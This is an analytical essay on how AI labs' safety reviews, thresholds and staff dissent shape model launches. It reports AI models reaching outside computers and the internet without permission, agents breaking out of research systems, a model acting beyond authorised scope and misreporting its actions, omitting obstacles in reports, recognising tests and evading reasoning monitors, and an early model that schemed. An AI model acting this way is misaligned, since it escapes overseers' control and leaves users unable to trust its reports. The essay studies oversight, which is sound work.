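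Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release the chatbot until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published that month, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first and didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was worried about the effect on its competitors, so it would have had the same reason to wait even if the model had passed every safety test.

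None of these companies had published capability thresholds at the time, and none named a reviewer who had blocked a launch. At Google, the engineers closest to the model wanted to release it, but management refused. The opposite happened with Bard.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In summer 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. Altman announced the first delay, of about a month, in June. He gave a research reason rather than a safety one, saying the company had achieved something unexpected and quite amazing but giving no details, according to *Techcrunch*, Liberal.gr's Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

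In July, a few days before the new date, Altman postponed the model's release again, this time indefinitely. He wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it could not recall the weights after publishing them.

Aidan Clark, the vice president who led the open-weight team, gave a broader reason. He said the model's capabilities were phenomenal, but he wanted to be sure that OpenAI would be proud of it in every respect, which could include quality as well as safety. Liberal.gr adds that earlier the same day the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its model before anyone could compare the two. But Altman announced the delay within hours, so Kimi K2 probably didn't cause it unless OpenAI knew it was coming.

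OpenAI released the model on 5 August under the name gpt-oss, about three weeks after the missed release date. According to its model card, OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker with the weights might. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results before the release and concluded that even this version didn't reach the High threshold. Altman didn't say whether the group had asked for the delay.

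### The pauses of July and August 2026

In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing got into outside organisations' computers without permission, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had responded in July by pausing all work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff soon restored a limited way to execute code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one. Four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a significant number of jobs involving Astra had still not resumed. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure systems.

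OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its own statement, OpenAI added that it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and would have government agencies test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

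This is the clearest case from 2026 in which a written rule contributed to a delay. OpenAI applied the rule more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. But it had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed Astra's release to customers.

OpenAI's posts don't name the person or team that proposed these pauses. Altman defended the pauses publicly, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if models' capabilities outstripped progress on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI would have had to repair its research systems anyway, because its agents had broken out of them.

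However, the pauses were evidently expensive, which suggests that OpenAI was not only trying to look careful. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring a model used about a fifth as much computing power as running it. OpenAI also could not count on Anthropic, its main competitor, to slow down. According to Axios, Anthropic had said days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

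The August changes also gave safety staff a new power over training. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As with an approval right, doubt is enough reason to pause, without proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI has not described a comparable rule for launches.

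### The pause that ended on 1 October

On 20 September, OpenAI began an 11-day pause in frontier model training after a research model reached the internet during training, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. ANI later reported that the monitoring system had flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a human responder began reviewing it three minutes after that.

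However, OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That is five times as long as the August procedure gave staff to rule out a false alarm. Staff may have cut off the model's access in time and ended the run later, or they may have missed the deadline. OpenAI then also paused training, tests and tool use for all its most capable models.

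During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, and some of these flaws let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, having decided for itself that its defences were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. The two organisations had not verified that OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

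A pause in training delays a launch only if it makes training finish after everything else the launch requires. Suppose Brackwater needs 14 more days to train its model and 35 more days to build a filter, and can do both at once. An 11-day pause would move the end of training to day 25, which is still before the filter is ready, so the forty customers would get the model on the same day.

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons unrelated to the September pause, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

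### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to CBS News, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying reliably within what users had authorised or for reporting accurately to them on the work it had done.

InfoCity reported that in tests GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes started tasks without asking permission, and that it tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. The model also misreported which actions it had taken. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) cited the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI does not appear to have published the test results, so outsiders can't tell how often any of this happened.

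Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose a Brackwater customer asks a model to update a budget, but one of the files is in a folder the model can't open. A lazy model would stop there, while a more persistent one would look for another copy and might use a password it finds in somebody's notes. Training that rewarded finished budgets, with no check on how the model finished them, would have encouraged it to use the password. If the model then reports only that the budget is ready, the customer has no reason to look for the intrusion.

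This case has the best evidence of any here that safety staff raised the concern. Mint credits OpenAI's safety team with finding the problems, and Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to the company's researchers. The head of safety systems also explained the decision publicly. But none of these accounts identifies who made the decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives management the final say. Jain's team may have persuaded a reluctant chief executive, or management may have lost interest in the model after seeing the results, before anyone had to argue against releasing it.

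OpenAI had several other reasons to wait. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a new flagship to sell. The day after the announcement, Altman was due to address OpenAI's developer conference, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing an unruly model a few weeks later would have been awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

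The faults would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. By his comparison, the cancellation was ordinary quality control, so it is weaker evidence of a safety team's power than a refusal to release a dangerous model that customers would have loved.

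But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and OpenAI was raising money.

### What OpenAI released instead

The cancellation applied to one tuned version, and OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCity, it planned to train the base further with reinforcement learning, use it to create new models in the GPT-6 series, and investigate the causes of the faults. Most of the money OpenAI had spent on the base was presumably not wasted.

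It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. The prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) imply that GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much to use as GPT-6 Astra. Customers could still buy a model from the new generation, which made the lack of a new Astra easier to accept.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancelled model had been due in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a new Astra, depending on the intended launch date. Some reports called the decision a delay, and others wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra but did release a better-performing Astra in its place.

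It is less clear that the replacement had fixed both faults. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent that couldn't run a check might hand over the finished code without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

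OpenAI released a model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one part of honest reporting, less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over honest reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, since inventing an action is more serious than leaving out an obstacle, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept the fault. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both models' scores on the same tests.

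In September, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. According to passages of the new system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. This makes such evidence harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than it does for customers.

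Barez welcomed the cancellation as "great news" but thought such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called it one small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. He thought the more companies talked about slowing down, the less they changed. The cancellation is some evidence against that, since OpenAI gave up a planned product, though only for weeks. Nobody outside the company checked whether the replacement met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.

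### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The delay gave Anthropic six more weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that smaller research projects are continuing.

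Scripps News reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today described a narrower pause, which covered some frontier models and would last until Anthropic had better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Neither report gave an end date. Anthropic had kept releasing new models in the preceding months, so the pause had not yet deprived customers of much.

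Amodei presented the six-week delay as a precaution and said that no safety or security incident had caused it. He did not indicate that a review had found a fault in a particular model. He announced the decision himself, and the reports mention no safety team that had asked for it. To support the delay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100.

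The company could also afford to wait. It had listed its shares eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU. But its new shareholders presumably wanted growth, and Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays".

Anthropic is also trying out a standing 14-day delay between training a more capable model and using it to develop later models. Safety work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. No reviewer has to object for the delay to apply, so safety staff have time to study a model before they have to justify holding it back.

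### How often a safety team caused the delay

| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Length | Released in the end | Other reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, as a company | OpenAI, as a company | Nine months | The full model | Publicity, according to critics |
| LaMDA, 2021–2023 | Google executives | Google executives | 22 months | Bard | Google's reputation |
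| First Claude, 2022–2023 | Anthropic, as a company | Anthropic, as a company | Most of a year | Claude | Using the model for research |
| Open-weight model, first delay, 2025 | Nobody, as far as is known; the stated reason was research | Altman announced it | About a month | gpt-oss, after the second delay | An unexpected research result |
| Open-weight model, second delay, 2025 | Not disclosed | Altman announced it | About three weeks | gpt-oss | Quality; a rival's release |
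| OpenAI's pauses, July and August 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work | GPT-6 Astra | Repairing its own systems |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Monitoring system and responders | Not disclosed | 11 days | No launch known to have waited for it | Repairing its own systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety team | Not disclosed | Never released; successor after 50 days | GPT-6.2 Astra | A recent flagship; faults that customers would dislike |
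| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Amodei | Amodei announced it | At least six weeks | Not yet known | New money from its listing |

In one of these nine cases, GPT-6.1 Astra, public accounts credit a safety team with raising the concern that stopped the launch. The evidence does not establish in any of the nine that a safety team made the decision or prevailed against management's wishes. The same is true of Meta's delay of its Muse model, which Zuckerberg disclosed.

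This count may understate the influence of safety teams. A company usually announces a delay in its own name or its chief executive's, whether management proposed it or agreed to it under pressure. Delays can also stay secret. The Wall Street Journal was first to report the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that drops a model before outsiders know its launch date may never have to explain why.

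The two formal requests for delay that Kolter described under oath are better evidence of a reviewer's influence. He testified in May, so the requests must have come before the 2026 delays in the table. They may have involved the open-weight model.

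## Why reviews usually change a launch instead of stopping it

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that worries reviewers usually still reaches customers, with extra safeguards, after a delay or in a restricted form. One reason is that the companies' own rules call for safeguards when a model turns out to be dangerous and seldom forbid its release. Safeguards also tend to cost much less than cancelling a product, and restricted access is a compromise when reviewers and executives disagree. Product teams learn what reviewers will accept and plan for it, so they may have little left to argue about by the formal review.

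### Thresholds that call for safeguards

A capability threshold usually works more as a list of tasks to finish before release than as a limit on what a company may release. OpenAI dropped its fixed ceiling on risk in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff can argue that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe enough to sell because it refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to trick it, because monitoring would catch malicious users before they did unacceptable harm, or because the people with access won't misuse it. A company can work on all three, so when a reviewer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, engineers can respond by building safeguards. OpenAI adds that reducing risk generally doesn't require making a model less capable, so the product can keep most of what customers pay for.

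OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally found that it does. A filter the model needs may therefore already exist by the time the Safety Advisory Group meets.

OpenAI may even relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. To do so, it must admit the change publicly, judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. One sensible reason for this is that withholding a model prevents less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. But if a reviewer wins a two-month delay, a careless competitor's release during that time could weaken her case.

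Even at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Only 27 days before Astra's release, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model might have reached that level.

This kind of rule stops a launch only when no available safeguard is good enough and someone with authority is willing to say so. Its defenders can argue that harm depends on who uses a model and under what controls, and that a flat ban would also keep the model from people who would use it well.

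### The price of a fix

Suppose Brackwater expects its new model to bring in $30 million a month for a year, until a successor replaces it. Cancelling the launch would cost $360 million in sales. A better filter would take six weeks and $5 million to build, and the delay would cost another $45 million in sales. If the filter also drove away 4% of customers over the remaining ten and a half months, that would add about $13 million. The total would be $63 million, roughly a sixth of the cost of cancellation, so an executive who would fight a cancellation might readily agree to the filter.

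Most of that $63 million comes from the delay. If Brackwater's engineers had started on the filter in March, it would have been ready for the June launch and cost about $19 million in all.

Some safeguards cost money for as long as the model is on sale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all customer use in which Astra works with tools, at "significant compute cost". If Brackwater spent a third of its revenue on computing and monitoring took a fifth of that, as OpenAI estimated for its research, monitoring would cost about 7% of revenue. That is a large expense, but much better for Brackwater than having no revenue from the model.

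Under OpenAI's framework, the managers who decide whether to launch a model also provide the resources for extra safeguards. A reviewer has to persuade the same people to fund a fix and delay the launch until it is ready. This gives her some reason to request a fix she expects them to approve, which may not be the most effective one.

Sometimes there is no easy fix. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because users run their own copies. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in how it carried out tasks, and a filter probably couldn't have removed them.

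### Restricted access as a compromise

A company has many options between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to nobody, so reviewers and executives can often compromise instead of fighting until one side loses. OpenAI's framework mentions identity checks, limits on how heavily a customer may use the model, and separate conditions for customers who want to train it further.

A cautious reviewer may prefer a restricted release to none. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, and if nobody has access to it, defenders can't use it to repair their systems before attackers develop something similar. Restricted access also produces evidence. Brackwater's forty trial customers, for example, might reveal an easy way around the filter that its own testers had missed.

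Releasing a model to trusted customers first depends on telling good customers from bad ones, and a thief who steals a trusted customer's password gets the same access as the customer. The limited release can also be too short for anyone to learn much from it, as when a company opens its model to forty customers on Monday and to the public on Friday.

### How a product team anticipates a refusal

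*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains how a veto can matter even if nobody uses it. It considers officials who want to spend as much as possible and put a single spending proposal to a public vote. If the voters reject the proposal, spending falls back to a level set by law, which might be zero. Voters who would prefer a modest school budget may approve a large one, because the alternative is no school.

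In *Models of vetoes and veto bargaining*, Charles Cameron and Nolan McCarty (2004) applied similar reasoning to the American president's veto over legislation. They also gave the example of a subordinate who brings a superior an alternative to current policy. A product team is in much the same position when it brings a launch plan to a safety reviewer.

Suppose we place the options for launching Brackwater's model on a scale from 0 to 10. No release is 0, and the product team's choice, general release in June with the existing filters, is 10. The numbers in between are later or more restricted launches. The head of safety prefers 3, perhaps a release to verified laboratories with a stricter filter. She judges every outcome by its distance from 3, so she finds 2 and 4 equally good.

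Suppose first that nobody can override her. If she refuses the plan, the outcome is 0, which is 3 away from what she wants. She will therefore accept any plan within 3 of what she wants, up to a limit of 3 + 3 = 6. The team wants to get as close to 10 as it can, so it proposes 6, and she accepts.

The veto has cost the product team 4 points, although an outsider who counted refusals would find none. But the head of safety has gained less than one might expect. A launch at 6 is exactly as bad for her as no launch, and the team has kept the whole benefit of the agreement for itself. (Romer and Rosenthal also assumed that people who are indifferent vote yes. Without that assumption the team would have to offer slightly less than 6.)

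Now suppose that the chief executive would override a refusal with probability q, and that the team would then get its full 10. That outcome is 7 away from what the head of safety wants. If she refuses, the distance she can expect on average is

(1 − q) × 3 + q × 7 = 3 + 4q.

If the chief executive would override her with probability q, she will accept a plan x above 3 as long as x − 3 is no more than 3 + 4q. Her limit therefore rises to 6 + 4q, which is 8 when q is one half. The team proposes 8 and she accepts, so again nobody sees a refusal.

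The team could instead provoke a refusal and hope for the override. This would get it 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise, or 10q on average. If q is one half, that average is 5, compared with 8 from the compromise. The compromise averages 6 + 4q, which is larger than 10q for any q below 1, so a team that cares about the average result will always prefer to compromise in those cases.

The same steps give the limit for a reviewer with other preferences. If her preferred outcome is r, from 0 to 5, the actual outcome is r away from it when her refusal holds and 10 − r away when the chief executive overrides her. Her limit is then 2r(1 − q) + 10q.

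| What the reviewer most wants | Launch if nobody can override her | Launch if half of refusals fail | Launch if every refusal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0 (no release) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the bottom row, a reviewer who thinks the model should never be released will still agree to a launch at 5 if she expects to lose half of her disputes, because refusing would give an even chance of 0 or 10. Her approval would then be poor evidence that she thought the launch was safe.

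The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove management's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. In this model, that change would move the launch from 8 to 6 if the reviewer wants 3. It would lead to more refusals only if the reviewer wanted no release at all.

These results rest on several assumptions. The team makes one offer, and each side knows what the other wants and how likely an override is. An override gives the team everything it wanted. The reviewer understands the plan, refusing does her no personal harm, and she thinks an outcome twice as far from what she wants is exactly twice as bad.

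Changing either of the last two assumptions makes her weaker. If the career damage from refusing is as bad for her as one extra point of distance, she accepts up to 7 even with a firm veto. If she cares about the square of the distance, so that extreme outcomes are disproportionately bad, she accepts up to about 8.4 instead of 8 when there is an even chance of an override.

Romer and Rosenthal's main result was that officials can get more from voters when the outcome of a refusal is worse for the voters. They also found that most voters could be better off if officials were allowed to impose some tax without asking, because officials could no longer threaten to close a school that already had a basic budget.

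A restricted trial could help a reviewer in the same way. Suppose Brackwater has already opened the model to a few verified laboratories, which counts as 2 on the scale, and the trial will continue even if she refuses a wider release. Refusing would then leave her only 1 point from what she wants, so she would accept nothing above 4. She gains 2 points by letting the team start the trial without her agreement, assuming the trial itself is fairly safe.

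In the model, refusals happen once the team is unsure what the reviewer wants. Suppose she has a firm veto, and the team thinks she is equally likely to want 3, which makes her limit 6, or 1, which makes it 2. A plan at 2 would certainly pass. A plan at 6 would pass half the time, so it is worth 3 on average, more than the certain 2. The team therefore proposes 6, and she refuses it if the team guessed wrong, which happens half the time.

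American presidents carry out veto threats fairly often, which suggests that such mistakes are common or that vetoes have other benefits. Guenther and Kernell, in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, counted 186 bills that reached the president's desk after he had threatened to veto them. He signed 133, Congress overrode his veto on eight, and the other 45 failed. Congress had presumably changed some of the 133 to satisfy him, and he may have been bluffing about others. Vetoes can also win a president votes, an incentive that safety reviewers lack, since blocking an employer's product mostly makes them enemies.

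A product team can also make another offer. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), proposals continue until the other side accepts one. A reviewer who wants 3 might then turn down 6 to make the team think she wants 1. Or the team might let her choose from a menu, as in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020). Brackwater could offer verified laboratories in June or general release with a stricter filter in August, so it wouldn't have to guess which she prefers.

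The product team also gains an advantage by choosing the tests. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) model a proposer who can run an experiment to persuade someone with a veto. They found that the proposer can do no better than to reveal nothing or run a test with two possible results. When the two sides expect to disagree enough, the test strictly benefits the proposer. A pass-or-fail test designed by the product team may therefore give a reviewer just enough information to get her to agree.

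### Four changed launches

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, where it also reported that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions and that later training had largely fixed this.

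Anthropic then released the finished model under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier one, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and better protection against theft of the weights. These safeguards addressed a different concern from Apollo's. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed its capability threshold for such weapons, but couldn't rule it out.

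Apollo could only advise, and it objected to a version that Anthropic may never have meant to sell. Anthropic therefore didn't override a refusal, and Apollo might not have objected to the finished model.

A risk threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI launched the agent in July 2025, a month after outlining its preparations for models that were approaching its High threshold in biology. It treated the agent as if it had reached that threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. OpenAI released it with training to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitoring of conversations and penalties for accounts that broke the rules. The agent also had to ask before taking consequential actions, and OpenAI left out ChatGPT's memory feature at first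 to limit the private information a malicious web page could steal.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction, so the decision seems to have come from executives' judgement rather than a threshold in the policy. It was also expensive, since many customers would have paid for the model. But the limited release brought Anthropic a good deal of favourable attention, and the company was short of computing power and might have had trouble serving everyone anyway.

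OpenAI changed the launch of GPT-6 Astra in several ways. It slowed the model's development in August, and on 1 September 2026, two days before the release, it still declined to say when the model would be broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Under the plan OpenAI published that day, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity at first. Access would later widen to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

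OpenAI had strong evidence that the danger was real. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI gave everyone outside the tester group a version trained to refuse more often. In tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, this version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts explains why OpenAI also had other defences, such as stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

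Some of the burden fell on ordinary customers. OpenAI warned that the monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run.

OpenAI also accepted a risk that a stricter reviewer might not have. It found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That is some reassurance, but the monitoring was meant as a backup in case the model did break them.

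### Telling a firm reviewer from a weak one

Rare refusals are not evidence of a strong review process, because powerless reviewers would leave the same record. If the chief executive overrides every refusal, the reviewer in the model accepts 10 and never refuses anything. A reviewer with a veto that nobody can override also always reaches agreement. Other observations can distinguish powerful reviewers from powerless ones.

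The most useful test of reviewers' influence is whether a launch changes when they become more worried and the product team doesn't. In the table, when a reviewer's preference moves from 3 to 2, the launch moves from 6 to 4 if her veto is firm and from 8 to 7 if half of her refusals fail. If every refusal fails, the launch doesn't move. Suppose a new experiment alarms Brackwater's safety staff but makes no difference to its customers. If the launch plan changes within the week, the staff probably have real influence. At OpenAI in April 2025, some testers felt the new version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and the company launched it unchanged.

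A change is also better evidence of a safety team's power if the company had to give up something it wanted to keep. Customers would want an agent to ask before it spends their money, so a product manager could have come up with that part of the ChatGPT agent launch. Interruptions to legitimate work and a large bill for monitoring are harder to explain unless somebody insisted on them. That person may not have been a reviewer, because OpenAI's management had its own reasons to be careful with Astra after the attack on Hugging Face.

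Comparing the first launch plan with the final one can understate the reviewer's influence. In the model, the team gives up 4 points before its first meeting with the reviewer, so somebody who found a draft at 6 and a launch at 6 would conclude that she had done nothing. It would be better to compare the final plan with what the team wanted before it knew her views, or with a similar product that didn't need her approval.

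Open disagreements are more direct evidence because they show how often the company abides by a refusal. If reviewers refused five plans and the company launched four of them unchanged, then q, the chance that the company overrides a refusal, is probably high.

How much the reviewers understand also matters. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who picks one plan from several that only he has seen. In one example, he has eight plans to choose from, and the responder can judge his choice only a quarter of the time. He offers a plan that is good for both sides in about 84% of cases. But when the responder can't judge the plan, she approves it only about 17% of the time, because he may have picked one that suits only him. Overall, 34% of proposals pass.

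A reviewer who has a real veto and can't follow the evidence should refuse often. If Brackwater's head of safety gets one evening with 300 pages and still approves nearly every launch, she may trust the team, or the team may have had few plans to choose from. In the example, even a responder who can never judge the plans should approve if there were three or fewer. If neither explanation holds, she probably expects to be overruled if she refuses. Ali and colleagues found that both sides can gain when the responder is better informed, because more good proposals pass. A product team that faces a real veto therefore has a selfish reason to explain its plans early and well, and a team that never does so may not think the veto is real.

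A firm reviewer should also refuse now and then, because teams sometimes misjudge what she will accept. If this happens in 5% of launches, she has a 36% chance of going 20 launches without a refusal, while a reviewer who can never block a launch is certain to have that record. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the reviewer is firm at 26%. Only people inside the company can do this calculation properly, because a team that is refused can return a few days later with a milder plan, and customers will see only the launch.

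## Dissent, resignation and leaks as influence on a launch

Safety staff who have no power to block a launch can still make it harder for the company to go ahead. They can argue with their managers, threaten to resign, publicly explain why they resigned, sign a letter with colleagues, or leak information to a reporter. These are forms of informal influence, the ability to change a decision without a formal right to make or block it.

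Employees of AI companies have used dissent, resignations and leaks to restore a chief executive and win better terms for people who leave, but they have seldom changed a launch. The best example of a changed launch is ChatGPT's "adult mode", which OpenAI shelved in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving it, as an employee does by resigning. Voice means trying to change it by complaining or protesting. Internal objections and joint letters by current employees are both voice. A threat to resign is voice backed by the possibility of exit. Someone who resigns with a public statement exits and then uses voice. A leak lets an employee complain to the public, usually anonymously, without leaving.

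Hirschman thought that voice, his term for complaining or speaking up, worked best when people could leave but didn't find it too easy. Managers can ignore people who can't leave, while people who can leave very easily may go without complaining. The people who care most about quality also tend to leave first. He observed that Nigeria's railways faced little pressure to improve because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

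Suppose nine reviewers at Brackwater vote on whether to recommend a launch, and five want to delay it. One of the five resigns in protest, and management replaces her with someone who favours the launch. The vote is now five to four for launching. Her resignation helps her cause only if the publicity, or the loss of her work, worries management more than her vote did.

Staying can also weaken an objector's influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them, and the officials had in effect given up the threat to resign. A safety researcher who objects to every launch and never leaves may lose influence in the same way.

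Hirschman also pointed out that people can't fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A customer who gives up on a bad car no longer has to drive it, but a researcher who thinks her company's next model could kill people is in just as much danger after she resigns. This gives her a reason to stay while she has some influence, and to keep speaking out if she leaves.

### What makes a threat to resign credible

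The better filter would cost Brackwater about $63 million, mostly in delayed sales. Suppose an engineer threatens to leave unless the company builds it, and replacing her would cost $4 million. The company would save money by letting her leave. Sixteen such engineers could persuade the company to build the filter, because losing them all would cost $64 million, but only if managers were certain they would all leave. If managers thought each had an even chance of staying, 32 engineers would be needed.

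A few employees with scarce skills can have as much influence as a larger group. If one engineer's departure would delay Brackwater's next model by three months, at $30 million a month, her threat to resign could succeed without anyone joining her, as long as managers saw more than a 70% chance that she meant it ($63 million ÷ $90 million). Safety reviewers rarely have this leverage, because a company can usually launch a model without them and might even launch it sooner.

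The threat also has more influence before a launch than after it. Leaks about the rushed testing of GPT-4o, for instance, reached the newspapers two months after OpenAI released the model. And resigning ends the threat, because once the engineer has left, Brackwater can't get her back by building the filter unless she offers to return.

Unvested shares make an employee's threat to resign less credible. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest over time, and an employee who leaves early forfeits those that haven't vested. Managers may reasonably doubt that she would give up $6 million in shares over a disagreement about a filter. If she does resign, outsiders have good evidence that she was sincere. A competitor can make her threat more credible by offering to replace the shares, but her departure is then weaker evidence of how strongly she feels.

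### The threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, about 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal.

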